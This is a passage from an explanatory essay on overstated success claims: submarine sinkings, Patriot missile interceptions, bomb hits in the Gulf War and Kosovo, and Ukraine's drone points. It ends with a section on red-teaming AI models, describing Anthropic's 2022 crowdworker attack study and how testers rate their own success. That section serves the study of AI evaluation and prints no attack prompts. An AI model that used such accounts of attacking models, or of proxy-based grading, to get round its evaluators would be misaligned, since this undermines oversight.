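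The committee could both overcount and undercount a single submarine's sinkings. The website On Eternal Patrol, which lists sinkings by individual submarines, notes that the committee credited USS *Albacore* with sinking a submarine chaser that survived the war and left out three small vessels that the submarine did sink. The Navy has never reopened the committee's list.

The intercepted messages do not settle every claim either, because some are garbled or only partly translated, and different ships could share a name. The League's earlier article found about 350 messages with information about previously unconfirmed torpedo attacks. About 57% showed that the torpedoes had missed, while others supported the captains' claims. In July 1944, for instance, USS *Thresher* claimed a destroyer and two cargo ships from one convoy, and the messages reported two ships as probably sunk. The 57% figure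 does not describe submarine claims in general, because it covers only doubtful cases that earlier research had failed to confirm.

About 150 attacks also had American evidence that looked strong but no Japanese confirmation. Some of the relevant records may be permanently lost, so a real hit could look like a false claim. Even if all 150 were hits missing from Alden's later count, the captains' totals would still be too high, and the inflation ratio for torpedo attacks would fall only from 1.47 to 1.36.

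### USS *Archerfish*

In November 1944 USS *Archerfish* fired six torpedoes at an aircraft carrier that had just left Tokyo Bay. According to Hirtle, the submarine's crew heard explosions while diving and assumed from them that the carrier had sunk, though it took almost seven hours to go down. Such evidence had misled many other captains. Commander Joseph Enright reported a carrier of 28,000 tons.

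Intelligence officers doubted Enright's claim to have sunk a carrier. According to Weapons and Warfare, the codebreakers believed that they had identified and located all of Japan's remaining carriers. Enright's division commander supported the claim with a sketch Enright had drawn of the ship, and the acting force commander credited Enright with 28,000 tons. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Archer-Fish (SS-311)*, the Americans learned only after the war that the ship was the *Shinano*, a new carrier of 59,000 tons. If the reviewers had trusted the codebreakers' list over Enright, they would have rejected a true report.

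On Eternal Patrol's *USS Archerfish (SS-311)* reports that the research group's wartime list credited the boat with four ships totaling 39,500 tons over her full record, while the committee credited her with two totaling 59,800 tons. By the committee's figures, the wartime list doubled the number of ships and understated their tonnage by a third.

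## Patriot interceptions and bomb hits in the 1991 Gulf War

In the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the US Army judged its Patriot missiles partly from computer records, whereas pilots and submarine captains in the Second World War had judged their own attacks. The Patriot system's computer recorded a "probable kill" when a missile exploded at the expected moment, even if the explosion was too far from the target to destroy it. The Army combined these records with the lack of damage on the ground and at first reported almost perfect success. It later lowered its figures in stages, and outside reviewers found strong evidence for only a few of the kills.

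### The computer's "probable kill"

The Army developed Patriot to shoot down aircraft and modified it in the late 1980s to intercept short-range missiles as well. Iraq's missiles were Soviet Scuds with longer fuel tanks and smaller warheads, so they flew about twice as far as the original. About 80 came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia, and Patriot engaged about 44 of them, according to *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review by an American Physical Society panel. To the Army, engaging a Scud meant firing at least one Patriot at it, whatever the result.

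A Patriot explodes near its target and throws about 1,000 metal pellets forward. Theodore Postol (1992), in *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War*, told Congress that beyond 5 to 10 meters, even one pellet is increasingly unlikely to hit. The pellets spread over an area that grows with the square of the distance, so a target six times as far away is in the path of a thirty-sixth as many.

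The chief engineer of the Army's Patriot office told the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that a Patriot missile's fuse could set off the warhead at up to six times the required distance. The chance of a kill would then be very low or zero, but "the system would still record a kill".

According to *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), a review for Congress, the record established that the computer had guided a Patriot to an object it was tracking as a ballistic missile, and that the Patriot had exploded within theoretically lethal range. The record could not show whether the pellets had hit anything, and the object was not always a warhead. Iraq's lengthened Scuds usually broke up as they fell, and Patriots often pursued the pieces. At least 45% of the 158 Patriots launched in the war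 went after debris or false targets, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*.

The Israelis quickly noticed the problem. On the first day that Patriots operated in Israel, the batteries reported hits on Scuds that went on to explode on the ground. Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defense analyst, testified that these reports meant only that the Patriots had exploded where and when their operators intended. Television viewers could make a similar mistake, because a Patriot that failed to find its target also made a flash when it destroyed itself in midair.

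Like many automated graders of AI output, the computer checked for a sign that usually accompanies success and could not detect success itself.

Better records might have exposed the error, but the Army did not routinely connect data recorders to Patriot units, apparently for fear of causing malfunctions. Lewis and Postol (1993) report in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* that three of about 47 engagements were digitally recorded. Operators could print radar data by pressing a button, but they had to remember to do so while under attack. Hildreth found such printouts for only about 20% of the kills the Army claimed.

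### No damage, therefore a kill

The Army's other main evidence came from reports of damage on the ground. If nobody had reported damage from a Scud's warhead, the Army's analysts took this as proof that Patriot had stopped the warhead.

This inference was reasonable in a crowded city. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research company MITRE, told the House committee that a Scud's 500 to 600 pounds of explosive would demolish almost any house, so an explosion would be unmistakable. But many of the Scuds the Army listed as destroyed came down in the desert, in the sea or in thinly populated areas. Hildreth estimated that in about 20% of the claimed kills, the warhead could have been heading for open or sparsely populated ground.

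The search for damage was also limited. Davis (1992) testified for GAO in *Operation Desert Storm* that the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory had produced the main report on damage. One engineer worked in Saudi Arabia for 5 days in February 1991 and 19 days in March. He covered about a third of the Saudi engagements and reached each site days or weeks after the impact, when people had often filled the crater and removed the debris. Some military units had not looked for damage at all. The laboratory still assumed that Patriot had destroyed every warhead for which it had no report of damage, and the Patriot project manager cited its report for all the engagements. One photograph that supposedly showed a disabled warhead actually showed a fuel tank.

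Some Scuds that Patriot never engaged turned out to be duds or burned only partially, and an observer told Hildreth that some warheads contained only concrete. If a Patriot had exploded near such a Scud, the Army could have counted it as a kill.

The Army's second source was a spreadsheet that an air defense office had compiled from telephone calls to units in the Gulf, Army staff and the Patriot project office. Davis found several cases in which operators had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. In others, the call notes described a Scud that Patriot had diverted, but the spreadsheet listed its warhead as destroyed. The official responsible was not surprised, because he had kept the spreadsheet to follow events and had never meant anyone to use it to measure performance.

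Hildreth found that when sources conflicted or had gaps, the Army seemed to favor those that suggested a kill. Its scoring system had no "unknown" category, so the analysts had to score doubtful cases as successes or failures. In one engagement, however, the Army recorded a failure even though Hildreth thought it could have claimed a kill by its own method.

The people who did the scoring had an interest in the result. Nine officials from the Patriot program office and related Army offices did the assessment with help from Raytheon, the missile's manufacturer. By April 1992, the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for analysis. Sullivan and colleagues concluded that a weapon's program office and its manufacturer should never be the only ones to study how it performed, however honest and skilled they are.

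### From 41 of 42 to 59%

General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, put Patriot's record at 33 for 33, and President George H. W. Bush put it at 41 of 42, according to TIME's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* (1992). The official figures then fell as follows.

| Date | Official claim | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| During the war | 41 of 42 Scuds | 98% |
| March 1991 | 45 of 47 Scuds | 96% |
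| May 1991 | 80% in Saudi Arabia, 50% in Israel | 69% |
| April 1992 | 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel | 59% |

Sullivan and colleagues calculated the last two overall rates as weighted averages, assuming 28 engagements over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel. The final rate of 59% amounts to 26 successes and 18 failures.

The Army also defined success generously. It counted a Scud as successfully engaged if Patriot had destroyed or damaged the warhead, made it burn only partially, or knocked the missile off course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* (1992). Critics counted only warheads destroyed in flight. The Army classed 22 of its 26 successes as destroyed or disabled warheads, so by its own figures the broad definition added little. The larger dispute was over whether Patriot had destroyed or disabled those 22 warheads.

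The Army's 40% success rate would mean about six successes in Israel. Moshe Arens, Israel's defense minister during the war, and General Dan Shomron, its military chief of staff, later said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. If they were right, even the Army's final, reduced claim was about six times too high. The Israelis applied a stricter test, counting any explosion on the ground as a failure, but they also had better evidence because they had searched the impact sites soon after each attack. Most of the sites were in and around Tel Aviv, where damage was easy to find.

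### What GAO's 9% measures

In its April 1992 revision, the Army had "high confidence" that Patriot had destroyed the warhead in only 25% of engagements, or about 11 Scuds. The deputy project manager told GAO that "high confidence" meant the Army was more confident about these cases than about the others, not that it was sure of them.

GAO then examined the evidence for this group in *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) and found strong evidence of a kill in about 9% of all engagements (about four Scuds) and weaker evidence in another 16% (about seven). The strong evidence included Patriot fragments or fragment holes in a recovered Scud, or radar data showing a Scud slowing sharply amid debris just after an interception. The weaker evidence was computer data showing that a Patriot had come close to a Scud, and reports that mentioned no ground damage.

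The 9% often quoted as Patriot's success rate is the share of engagements with strong evidence of success. The true rate could be higher, because a warhead that blew up over the desert might leave nothing to find. It could also be lower, since the House committee doubted even the few best-supported kills. GAO concluded that the data needed to determine how well Patriot had performed did not exist.

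For the same reason, nobody can calculate a reliable inflation ratio for Patriot. The Army claimed 26 successes, so the ratio would be 2.4 if 11 were real and 6.5 if four were. Hildreth told Congress that the Army's original data and method could support a claim of only one destroyed warhead, but he was assessing the Army's evidence, not estimating how many Scuds Patriot had stopped.

### The television pictures

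Television crews had filmed many of the engagements, but the Army had not used their footage as evidence. Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied it and by April 1992 had found about 25 clear misses and only one clear interception, which might have been of a piece of debris. In all but two to four of the attempts, the Patriot missed by hundreds of meters or more.

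Postol then calculated how likely one hit and 25 misses would be if the Army's claims were true. Suppose that crews fired three Patriots at each Scud, and that each Patriot had the same independent chance *h* of hitting. The chance that at least one hits is 1 − (1 − *h*)³. This equals the 80% claimed for Saudi Arabia when *h* is about 0.42, so a sample of 26 Patriots should contain about 11 hits. Postol put the odds against seeing just one at more than 60,000 to 1. If the interception rate was 40%, the odds were about 17 to 1.

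Clouds and camera positions determined what the crews could film, so the footage was not the random sample that the calculation assumes. Even so, an 80% rate could be correct only if the cameras had missed nearly all the successes.

Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at a Washington research institute, objected that news cameras were too slow. They recorded 30 frames a second, and a Scud could travel tens of meters between frames. Even a perfectly timed explosion in front of the Scud would therefore tend to appear behind it in the next frame, and the viewer would mistake a hit for a miss.

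Lewis and Postol's later method allowed for the Scud's movement between video frames. They measured the gap between the Scud and the center of the explosion in the first frame that showed both, and called an attempt a clear miss only if the gap was at least three times the distance the Scud moved from one frame to the next. The Patriot could have exploded at most one frame earlier, so the Scud was at least two frames' travel away when it did. For a Scud moving at 2 kilometers a second, that is about 130 meters, far beyond the lethal range of 5 to 10 meters. Filming at an angle shortens the apparent gap and the Scud's apparent movement between frames in about the same proportion.

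By this test, 24 of 32 attempted interceptions were clear misses. In the other eight, the glare of the explosion hid the Scud, so Lewis and Postol could not measure the distance. They judged these cases by what happened next, such as whether a bright object continued on the same path and whether a flash appeared when it reached the ground. With further footage, they scored 29 engagements and found no destroyed warheads. They counted 28 as failures and could not settle the other because the Scud might have landed outside the defended area.

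The Army's total allowed for only 18 failures in all 44 engagements. The video count is still 26 failures without the unsettled case and two possible duplicates. Even if every engagement the cameras missed was a success, one side or the other must be wrong about at least eight engagements.

### What video could prove

GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) concluded that the videotapes could not reliably show how many Scuds Patriot had hit or missed. Its reasons included the slow frame rate, the lack of depth in single-camera pictures, and the possibility that editors had spliced different engagements together. GAO based this conclusion on expert opinion and did not conduct its own technical review of the tapes. It also asked whether the videos could conclusively prove that Patriot had hit no Scuds, which is a demanding test.

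Sullivan and colleagues examined the method in detail and largely defended it. They agreed that the cameras could not measure a miss of ten meters but said they could reveal one of several hundred. The panel did not reanalyze the tapes, so it could not confirm the individual measurements. One of its six members also had reservations about whether the bright object in the pictures was always the warhead. The object's speed reassured the others. It reached the ground in about 10 seconds, as a warhead should, while an empty fuel tank would have taken 25 to 50.

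Raytheon engineers Stein and Kantelis replied with Zimmerman in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999). They sorted the 29 engagements by the best evidence of failure in each, and accepted that evidence in the eight where a Scud had caused extensive damage. The evidence was mainly clear misses in only four others, and flashes on the ground in 12. They argued that hardly any successful interception could have passed all of Lewis and Postol's tests, because a Scud disabled by a few pellets might keep its course, look unchanged and still make a flash when it hit the ground.

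The contradiction with the Army's total depends heavily on those flashes. Stein and colleagues counted only 12 failures from damage and clear misses, which would fit within the Army's 18. They argued that a heavy, fast object could cause a flash on impact without any explosion. By the panel's estimates, an intact Scud would strike with 2,700 million joules, more than twice the 1,100 million in its explosive. But the videos show no intact Scud reaching the ground, and a separated warhead would strike with only 74 million. Stein and colleagues answered that far smaller objects had produced similar flashes in tests. A flash is therefore weaker evidence of a live warhead than a wrecked building is, though six of the 18 flashes the panel listed came with extensive damage.

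Stein and colleagues also cited two engagements in which the video showed only clear misses, but searchers had found Scud debris that had holes from Patriot fragments or contained Patriot parts. If that evidence is sound, people scoring engagements from video can count a success as a failure. Outsiders cannot check the evidence because the Army has kept its scores for individual engagements secret. In 1994 the American Physical Society offered to study the videos and the Army's data together, but the Defense Department replied that another review would not add significantly to what it knew.

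The videos are strong evidence against a success rate of 80% but weaker evidence for a rate of zero. They also show that the absence of damage could be a poor sign of success. If Lewis and Postol were right about all 28 failures, the public record mentions extensive damage from only eight of them. An assessor who counted every engagement without such damage as a success would have reported the other 20 failures (71%) as kills.

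### The F-117's bombs

Claims for guided bombs had similar problems. After the war, the Defense Department and the manufacturer of the F-117 stealth bomber claimed that 80% of the plane's laser-guided bombs had hit their targets. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), an audit of the whole air campaign, put the rate at 41% to 60%.

The 80% rate was higher because it left out bombs that pilots had planned to drop but never released, and because it counted hits that no other evidence confirmed. Working back from the published percentages gives the approximate size of each effect.

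| Step | Out of every 100 planned bombs |
|---|---|
| Released | 75 |
| Reported as hits (80% of those released) | 60 |
| Reported as hits and corroborated | 41 |

The first correction changes the denominator, just as counting every aircraft sent changed it in Butt's figures. A pilot who brings a bomb home because cloud hid the target has not reported a false success, so there is a fair case for leaving unreleased bombs out of a measure of accuracy, as long as the exclusion is stated clearly.

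Only the second correction concerns the accuracy of the reports. If 41 of the 75 released bombs had corroborated hits, the hit rate for released bombs was at least 55%, compared with the claimed 80%. Some of the uncorroborated hits may have been real, so 41% is a minimum, like the 9% for Patriot. The reports overstated hits by a factor of at most about 1.5.

Claims of hits were often difficult to corroborate. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), an earlier summary of the same audit, compares a database of strikes on 862 targets with the Defense Intelligence Agency's damage reports. The agency had not assessed every target, and when several kinds of aircraft had bombed the same one, its reports could not show which had done the damage. GAO still concluded that many claims for the F-117, the Tomahawk cruise missile and laser-guided bombs were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the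 best data or impossible to verify. TIME had reported in 1992 that, according to internal Pentagon studies, only about half of the 288 Tomahawks fired had hit their targets, compared with an earlier figure of 85%.

Slow damage assessment also led to the opposite error. Commanders who did not know that a target was already destroyed sent aircraft to bomb it again. This was one reason targets assessed as destroyed had received, on average, more than 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones.

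### Counting a fraction of the claims

Vehicles were harder to assess than buildings. Pilots bombed from medium and high altitudes, partly for safety. They told GAO they could not always distinguish a tank from a truck, or see whether a target was already destroyed. Many of the supposed Scud launchers they hit turned out to be fuel trucks or similar vehicles. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, United Nations inspectors found no hard evidence after the war that air attacks had destroyed any mobile launchers.

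During the war, American staffs adjusted for inflated claims by counting only a fixed fraction of the vehicles that some pilots claimed. The method is quick and needs no new evidence about individual attacks, but it works only while those pilots keep overstating their results by the same ratio.

In a long campaign against the same army, the share of claimed tanks that were already wrecks is likely to rise as wrecks accumulate. Suppose pilots claim 100 tanks in the first week, of which 20 were already wrecks, and another 100 in the fifth week, of which 60 were. Counting half the claims gives 50 for each week, when the true numbers are 80 and 40. The total of 100 is only slightly below the true 120, but the weekly figures don't show that the rate of destruction halved. To set the fraction properly, a staff would have to compare some claims with wrecks on the ground, as a survey team did in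 Kosovo in 1999.

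## Vehicles and missile launchers destroyed: Kosovo, Ukraine and Iran

In the spring of 1999, NATO aircraft bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop its forces from driving ethnic Albanians out of the Serbian province of Kosovo. Pilots reported 181 successful strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, which are tracked artillery vehicles that look like tanks from the air. NATO's analysts later accepted 93 of these claims, but searchers on the ground found only 26 wrecks. In 1991, American staffs had discounted some pilots' vehicle claims by a fixed fraction. NATO's analysts in 1999 instead checked each claim separately, but their results were still disputed.

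### From 150 tanks to 13

In the last days of the war, American military leaders claimed that NATO had destroyed half of the 300 Serbian tanks in Kosovo, according to Haun's *Attacking Fielded Forces* (2019). On 10 June General Henry Shelton, the highest-ranking American officer, gave figures of about 120 tanks, 220 armored personnel carriers and up to 450 artillery pieces and mortars. *Disjointed War*, a RAND study, notes that the briefing chart did not specify whether NATO had destroyed, damaged or merely attacked these vehicles. But Defense Secretary William Cohen spoke of "destroying" them, and the general who explained the chart called them "kills".

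General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, soon lowered the tank count to 110. Lambeth (2001) reports in *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* that Clark had concluded many of the supposed tanks were decoys.

The Serbian commander, General Nebojsa Pavkovic, admitted losing only 13 tanks, six personnel carriers and 27 artillery pieces. He also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO planes, but Lambeth counts two aircraft lost to enemy fire. His figure for tanks could still be right, since an army usually knows its own losses better than the enemy's, but he had an obvious reason to understate his losses.

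In September 1999 Clark published the results of a full review, which put the number of tanks hit at 93. In May 2000 Newsweek reported a figure of 14 from an unpublished draft report on the ground search.

NATO observers counted 220 tanks leaving Kosovo during the Serbian withdrawal, but this didn't establish how many NATO had destroyed, because nobody knew how many had been there. Estimates ranged from 300 to 400, which left between 80 and 180 tanks unaccounted for. NATO might have destroyed them, or they might have left earlier, left unseen or never been in Kosovo.

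### A second source for every success

Brigadier General John Corley of the US Air Force led the review, in which about 200 people worked around the clock for nine weeks. They began with 1,955 pilot reports of hits on mobile targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000). They accepted a report only if at least one other source supported it, such as cockpit video, a satellite photograph, an intelligence report, or an account from an airborne controller who had directed strikes in the area.

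Castle's *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* (1999) gives the results for tanks and self-propelled guns.

| Analysts' verdict | Pilots' claims |
|---|---|
| Wreck found on the ground | 26 |
| Accepted on other evidence | 67 |
| Duplicate report of another hit | 19 |
| Decoy | 9 |
| Not confirmed | 60 |
| Total | 181 |

The pilots' inflation ratio was 1.9 if only the 93 accepted hits were real. Unconfirmed hits may also have been real, and if all 60 were, the ratio falls to 1.2. If only the 26 wrecks were real hits, it rises to 7.0.

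The analysts accepted slightly smaller shares of the other claims: 48% for personnel carriers, 45% for artillery and mortars, and 42% for other military vehicles.

They also looked for the double counting that had inflated fighter pilots' claims in 1940. *True Blue* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) reports that they treated a claim as a duplicate if it lay within two nautical miles of another strike on a vehicle. This rule could have removed some genuine hits, since two tanks from the same unit might easily be closer together than that. Rebecca Grant, who wrote the article, had advised the Air Force on its analysis of the war.

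A second source is useful only if it helps distinguish a hit from a miss. Suppose that half of all pilot reports are true, and that cockpit video appears to show a hit in 80% of true cases and 10% of false ones. Of the reports the video supports, 89% will be true. But if the second source is a flash that satellites detect in 95% of both true and false cases, 50% of the reports it supports will be true, the same as before.

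John Barry, who co-wrote the Newsweek article, argued that many of the accepted hits had this weakness. He wrote in Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000) that 55% of the accepted hits rested on the pilot's report and one other source. In just over 40% of these cases, that source was a bomb flash detected by infrared satellites. The flash showed that the pilot had dropped a bomb, but usually not what the bomb had hit. If Barry's figures are right, more than a fifth of the accepted hits had no useful corroboration.

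Stephen Aubin, who had defended the review in the magazine, agreed that 55% of the hits had only one additional source. He replied that in these cases the source had been strong enough to remove all doubt, but he did not mention the flashes.

Corley had made the evidence sound stronger when he presented it in 1999, saying that three or more sources were available more than 85% of the time. Aubin explained that this figure applied only to the other 45% of the hits, which would mean that about 38% of all accepted hits had three or more sources. Corley conceded that he had not been very clear.

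NATO's Joint Analysis Center had separately estimated that pilots hit 110 tanks and at most 341 artillery positions. Corley's team accepted 93 tank hits, fewer than the center, but 389 artillery hits, which was more. Barry asked how the team could have confirmed so many artillery hits when Air Force intelligence could not establish whether the positions had contained any guns.

### What the searchers found

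A team of about 35 specialists searched Kosovo on foot and by helicopter in July 1999, visiting 429 locations. They found 14 wrecked tanks and 12 wrecked self-propelled guns. Newsweek's count of 14 and NATO's count of 26 therefore came from the same search, and differed only because NATO included the guns.

A wreck where a pilot reported a hit is strong evidence of that hit, so a ground search has high precision. Its recall is harder to judge, because the enemy may have removed or repaired damaged vehicles. The US Army took the absence of damage on the ground in 1991 as evidence that Patriot missiles had worked, and the critics took the absence of wrecks in Kosovo as evidence that bombs had missed. Both inferences depend on how likely searchers were to find damage or wrecks if there had been any.

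If all 93 accepted hits were real, the team found wrecks for only 28% of them. The review's defenders thought this was reasonable, because the team reached the sites between four weeks and three months after the attacks. Armies routinely recover damaged vehicles to repair or use for parts. Grant wrote that the Serbs had deployed about a hundred heavy transporters during the withdrawal. Corley showed video of transporters carrying personnel carriers and other equipment under covers. Pilots had often reported that a vehicle they hit was gone the next day.

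The searchers' draft report gave this explanation less support. According to Barry, they looked for tracks left by towed vehicles and found no evidence that anyone had removed equipment. They also found no debris in the craters, even though a recovery crew would have had little reason to pick up every fragment. This contradicts Corley's account of the same search. He had told reporters that scars in the earth clearly showed where the Serbs had dragged vehicles to the road.

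*Disjointed War* also doubts that the Serbs removed many wrecks, since they had few heavy transporters and were constantly exposed to air attack. By 30 April the analysts could confirm hits on only 11 tanks. The other 82 of the 93 hits came in the last six weeks of the war, so the Serbs had less time to remove wrecks than the age of the oldest sites suggests. But a tank with a broken track or a damaged engine would not have left a wreck if its crew could repair it on the spot.

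The searchers had particular trouble confirming a B-52 strike near Mount Pastrik, where Serbian troops had gathered to fight Albanian guerrillas. At Clark's press conference, a pilot said the strike had destroyed "quite a few vehicles". The team searched the area extensively but found no wrecks or fragments.

In its arms-control declarations, Yugoslavia listed 1,025 tanks in 1999 and 1,016 in 2000, a drop of nine. Searchers had found 14 tank wrecks in Kosovo alone, so the small drop is weak support for the low estimates. The declared number of self-propelled guns fell by only one, compared with the 12 wrecks. Yugoslavia may have misreported its equipment or replaced some of the losses, so the declarations cannot show how many vehicles NATO destroyed. They are even less useful for counting hits, because they would still include damaged tanks.

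Haun, who had flown an A-10 attack aircraft in the war, returned in 2010 to six of the sites he had bombed. At one, he had reported destroying a self-propelled gun. Two brothers from the village confirmed the hit and said the gun had burned completely. Other damaged vehicles had stayed until the Serbs or NATO's peacekeepers towed them away. Of the vehicles and guns Haun had attacked, the Serbs had abandoned only those hit in the final days of the war.

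At another site Haun had bombed a long metal building after seeing earth banks like those the Serbs used to protect tanks, and tank tracks leading to the building. It burned with the same yellowish-green smoke that another crew had reported after a similar attack, and for more than a decade he believed he had destroyed Serbian armor. His bombs had actually destroyed a tractor, a car and 60 sheep. The family who owned the building told him that the tanks had left the day before the attack.

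Haun found that witnesses supported his reports when he had been able to see and identify the target. He had chosen sites near main roads, partly because unexploded bombs made other sites dangerous, and he calls the evidence anecdotal and biased. His visits gave some support to both sides. The Serbs did remove some damaged vehicles, and an experienced pilot could still be wrong when several signs all suggested a successful strike.

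### The accusation of a cover-up

Newsweek accused the US Air Force of suppressing the searchers' report because its figures were embarrassing. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) described Corley's later review as "more to the liking" of NATO and the Pentagon. Barry wrote that Clark had told the commander of US air forces in Europe that he could not admit to NATO's political leaders that a hasty look on the ground had found very little.

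Aubin replied that nobody had suppressed the draft, which was in official archives and had gone to the Army and other government bodies. He said Corley's team had used it as one of several sources. The search team's deputy leader, Lieutenant Colonel Michael Duvall, said its job had been to investigate what equipment remained, not to count successful strikes.

Lambeth also thought the accusation was overblown. The Air Force had sponsored his study, and Corley had asked RAND to contribute to the assessment. But Lambeth judged the bombing of Serbian troops almost completely ineffective. Others also had an interest in the result because, as Grant pointed out, the number of wrecked tanks mattered in a long-running argument over whether aircraft could defeat an army without ground troops.

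The most important of the low figures, the 26 wrecks, was public long before Newsweek's article. Clark had included it in his presentation in September 1999, and Castle reported the next day that NATO had physical evidence for only a fraction of the destruction it claimed. The other 67 hits remained in dispute.

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different things.

| What was counted | Number |
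|---|---|
| Pilots' reports of hits on tanks and self-propelled guns | 181 |
| Tanks announced as destroyed on 10 June | about 120 |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns that analysts accepted as hit | 93 |
| Wrecks of tanks and self-propelled guns | 26 |
| Wrecks of tanks alone | 14 |
| Tanks that the Serbian commander admitted losing | 13 |

Later accounts have sometimes blurred these categories. Haun, for example, describes the 67 vehicles without wrecks as "severely damaged". Lambeth says NATO labelled them "assessed strikes", meaning only that there were signs a weapon may have hit a valid target. An accepted hit could also have been on the wrong kind of vehicle. The searchers thought that pilots had probably mistaken some military trucks and many civilian vehicles for tanks or personnel carriers.

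The 26 wrecks are a minimum for the vehicles destroyed, since the team may have missed some and the Serbs may have removed others. *Disjointed War* concludes that the full extent of the damage is uncertain but that NATO probably did not destroy many vehicles beyond repair. If so, the figure of 120 tanks "destroyed" was several times too high, even if most of the 93 hits were real.

### Ukraine's points for confirmed strikes

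The war in Ukraine has produced far more video evidence than the war in Kosovo did. Ukrainian drone units film their attacks on Russian forces, and the government awards them points for confirmed strikes. They can exchange these points for more drones and other equipment. Euromaidan Press reports that about 95% of the drone units use the scheme.

The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* describes how a unit documented one attack. The attacking drone's camera showed a Russian soldier starting to run before the picture cut out. A surveillance drone then filmed his motionless body. Each claim is supposed to have at least two supporting videos, which deals with the problem that the attacking drone's camera usually stops working on impact.

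Ukraine's defense ministry recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025, according to Military Times. They included nearly 240,000 hits on people, 62,000 on light vehicles, 29,000 on heavy vehicles and 32,000 on drones. These four groups account for about 44% of the total.

Good video can confirm that a drone reached a target and show what kind of target it was. It may also show a vehicle burning or a crew running away. It is less useful for telling whether a vehicle was already disabled, whether the Russians could repair it, or whether a motionless soldier was dead. To detect duplicate claims, reviewers must also know when and where each video was filmed.

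The number of hits may therefore be much higher than the number of targets destroyed, even if every video is genuine. Official language does not make the distinction clear. In *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026), the defense ministry describes one monthly total as both targets "engaged" and targets "neutralized", and calls other months' totals "verified strikes".

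Rewards encourage units to film and report successes they might otherwise have left out, which raises recall. Some successes will still be missing from the total, because a real hit with no usable video earns nothing. Rewards also give units a reason to submit doubtful videos and to describe a target as a more valuable type. The same problem arises when companies pay people to find successful attacks on AI models.

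The reward also influences which targets units attack. In the fall of 2025 the government doubled the points for killing or seriously wounding a soldier, and the Post attributes some of the later rise in reported Russian casualties to the decision to target soldiers. Officials also regularly add new kinds of targets to the scheme. The monthly total rose from about 105,800 strikes in January 2026 to more than 181,000 in May. This increase could reflect more attacks, better aim, fuller reporting, a wider range of targets or looser checking. The totals alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

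Neither the ministry's statements nor the news reports about them give the results of any audit or the share of claims that reviewers reject. The Post could not independently verify the videos it described. A rejection rate would not show how many false claims reviewers accept. To measure that, someone independent would have to re-examine a random sample of the accepted claims.

The lack of published checks also makes accusations of fraud harder to answer. A video circulating on Russian channels alleged that Ukrainian soldiers were submitting old, fake or AI-generated clips to earn points. Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency, dismissed it as disinformation in *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation*. The allegation is not good evidence that the official totals are inflated, but confirming those totals would still require other evidence.

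### Iran's nuclear sites and missile launchers

In June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and President Donald Trump said the attack had "obliterated" them. Within days, news organizations reported a preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency that the attack had set Iran's nuclear program back by only a few months. The administration rejected that assessment, and the Pentagon later estimated the delay at one to two years. The disagreement was mainly about how much damage the bombs had done underground and how quickly Iran could recover, not about whether they had hit the sites.

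After the strikes of February to April 2026, officials described severe damage to Iran's missile forces, but news organizations reported intelligence estimates that about half of the missile launchers had survived. The Pentagon denied those reports.

Mobile launchers are difficult to count because crews can move them, hide them in tunnels and set out decoys. In Kosovo, the Serbs built imitation guns from wood-burning stoves with angled chimneys. They also put containers of water inside decoys so that the water would warm in the sun and imitate the heat of a real vehicle. A strike on a good decoy can look like a success in both the pilot's report and the video. Analysts who mistake surviving decoys for launchers can make the opposite error and overstate how many launchers the enemy has left.

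Tunnels also make it harder to define which launchers count as lost. Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and air strikes destroy 30 and trap another 20 behind collapsed tunnel entrances. One official could truthfully say that half the launchers are out of action, while another could say that 70% have survived. Once crews dug out the trapped launchers, the share out of action would fall to 30%.

A drop in missile fire would not show how many launchers had been destroyed either. Crews may stop firing because their launchers are wrecked or trapped, or because they are hiding or saving missiles. Haun makes a similar point about Kosovo, where the threat of air attack led the Serbs to hide their tanks.

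The number of launchers destroyed in Iran is not settled. The reported estimates and the Pentagon's denial cannot be checked against a ground search like the one in Kosovo, and even the Kosovo search left 67 of the 93 accepted hits in dispute.

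## People who test AI models and rate their own attacks

Unlike pilots and missile crews, who often could not see what they had hit, people who attack AI models can read the model's whole reply, and anyone else can read it later. Testers can still be wrong about their results, because they have to decide whether a reply is bad enough to count and may not know whether its contents are true.

### Anthropic's 2022 study

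In Anthropic's 2022 experiment, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks, which produced about ten times as much data as a similar earlier public collection. The models they attacked are now long out of date. The largest had 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and all of them could only hold a conversation.

Ganguli and colleagues report that after each message, the crowdworker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. The crowdworkers' ratings of their own success clustered at the two ends of the 0-to-4 scale, with more at 0 than at 4. On average, they reported success in about 35% of attacks.

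The researchers let each crowdworker decide what counted as "harmful" because they considered the term too complex and subjective to define. Chouldechova and colleagues find that red-teaming studies seldom set out systematic criteria for success, and argue that without them it makes little sense to ask how accurate a judge is. The 35% figure also depends heavily on a few people's standards, since about 50 of the crowdworkers made some 80% of the attacks.

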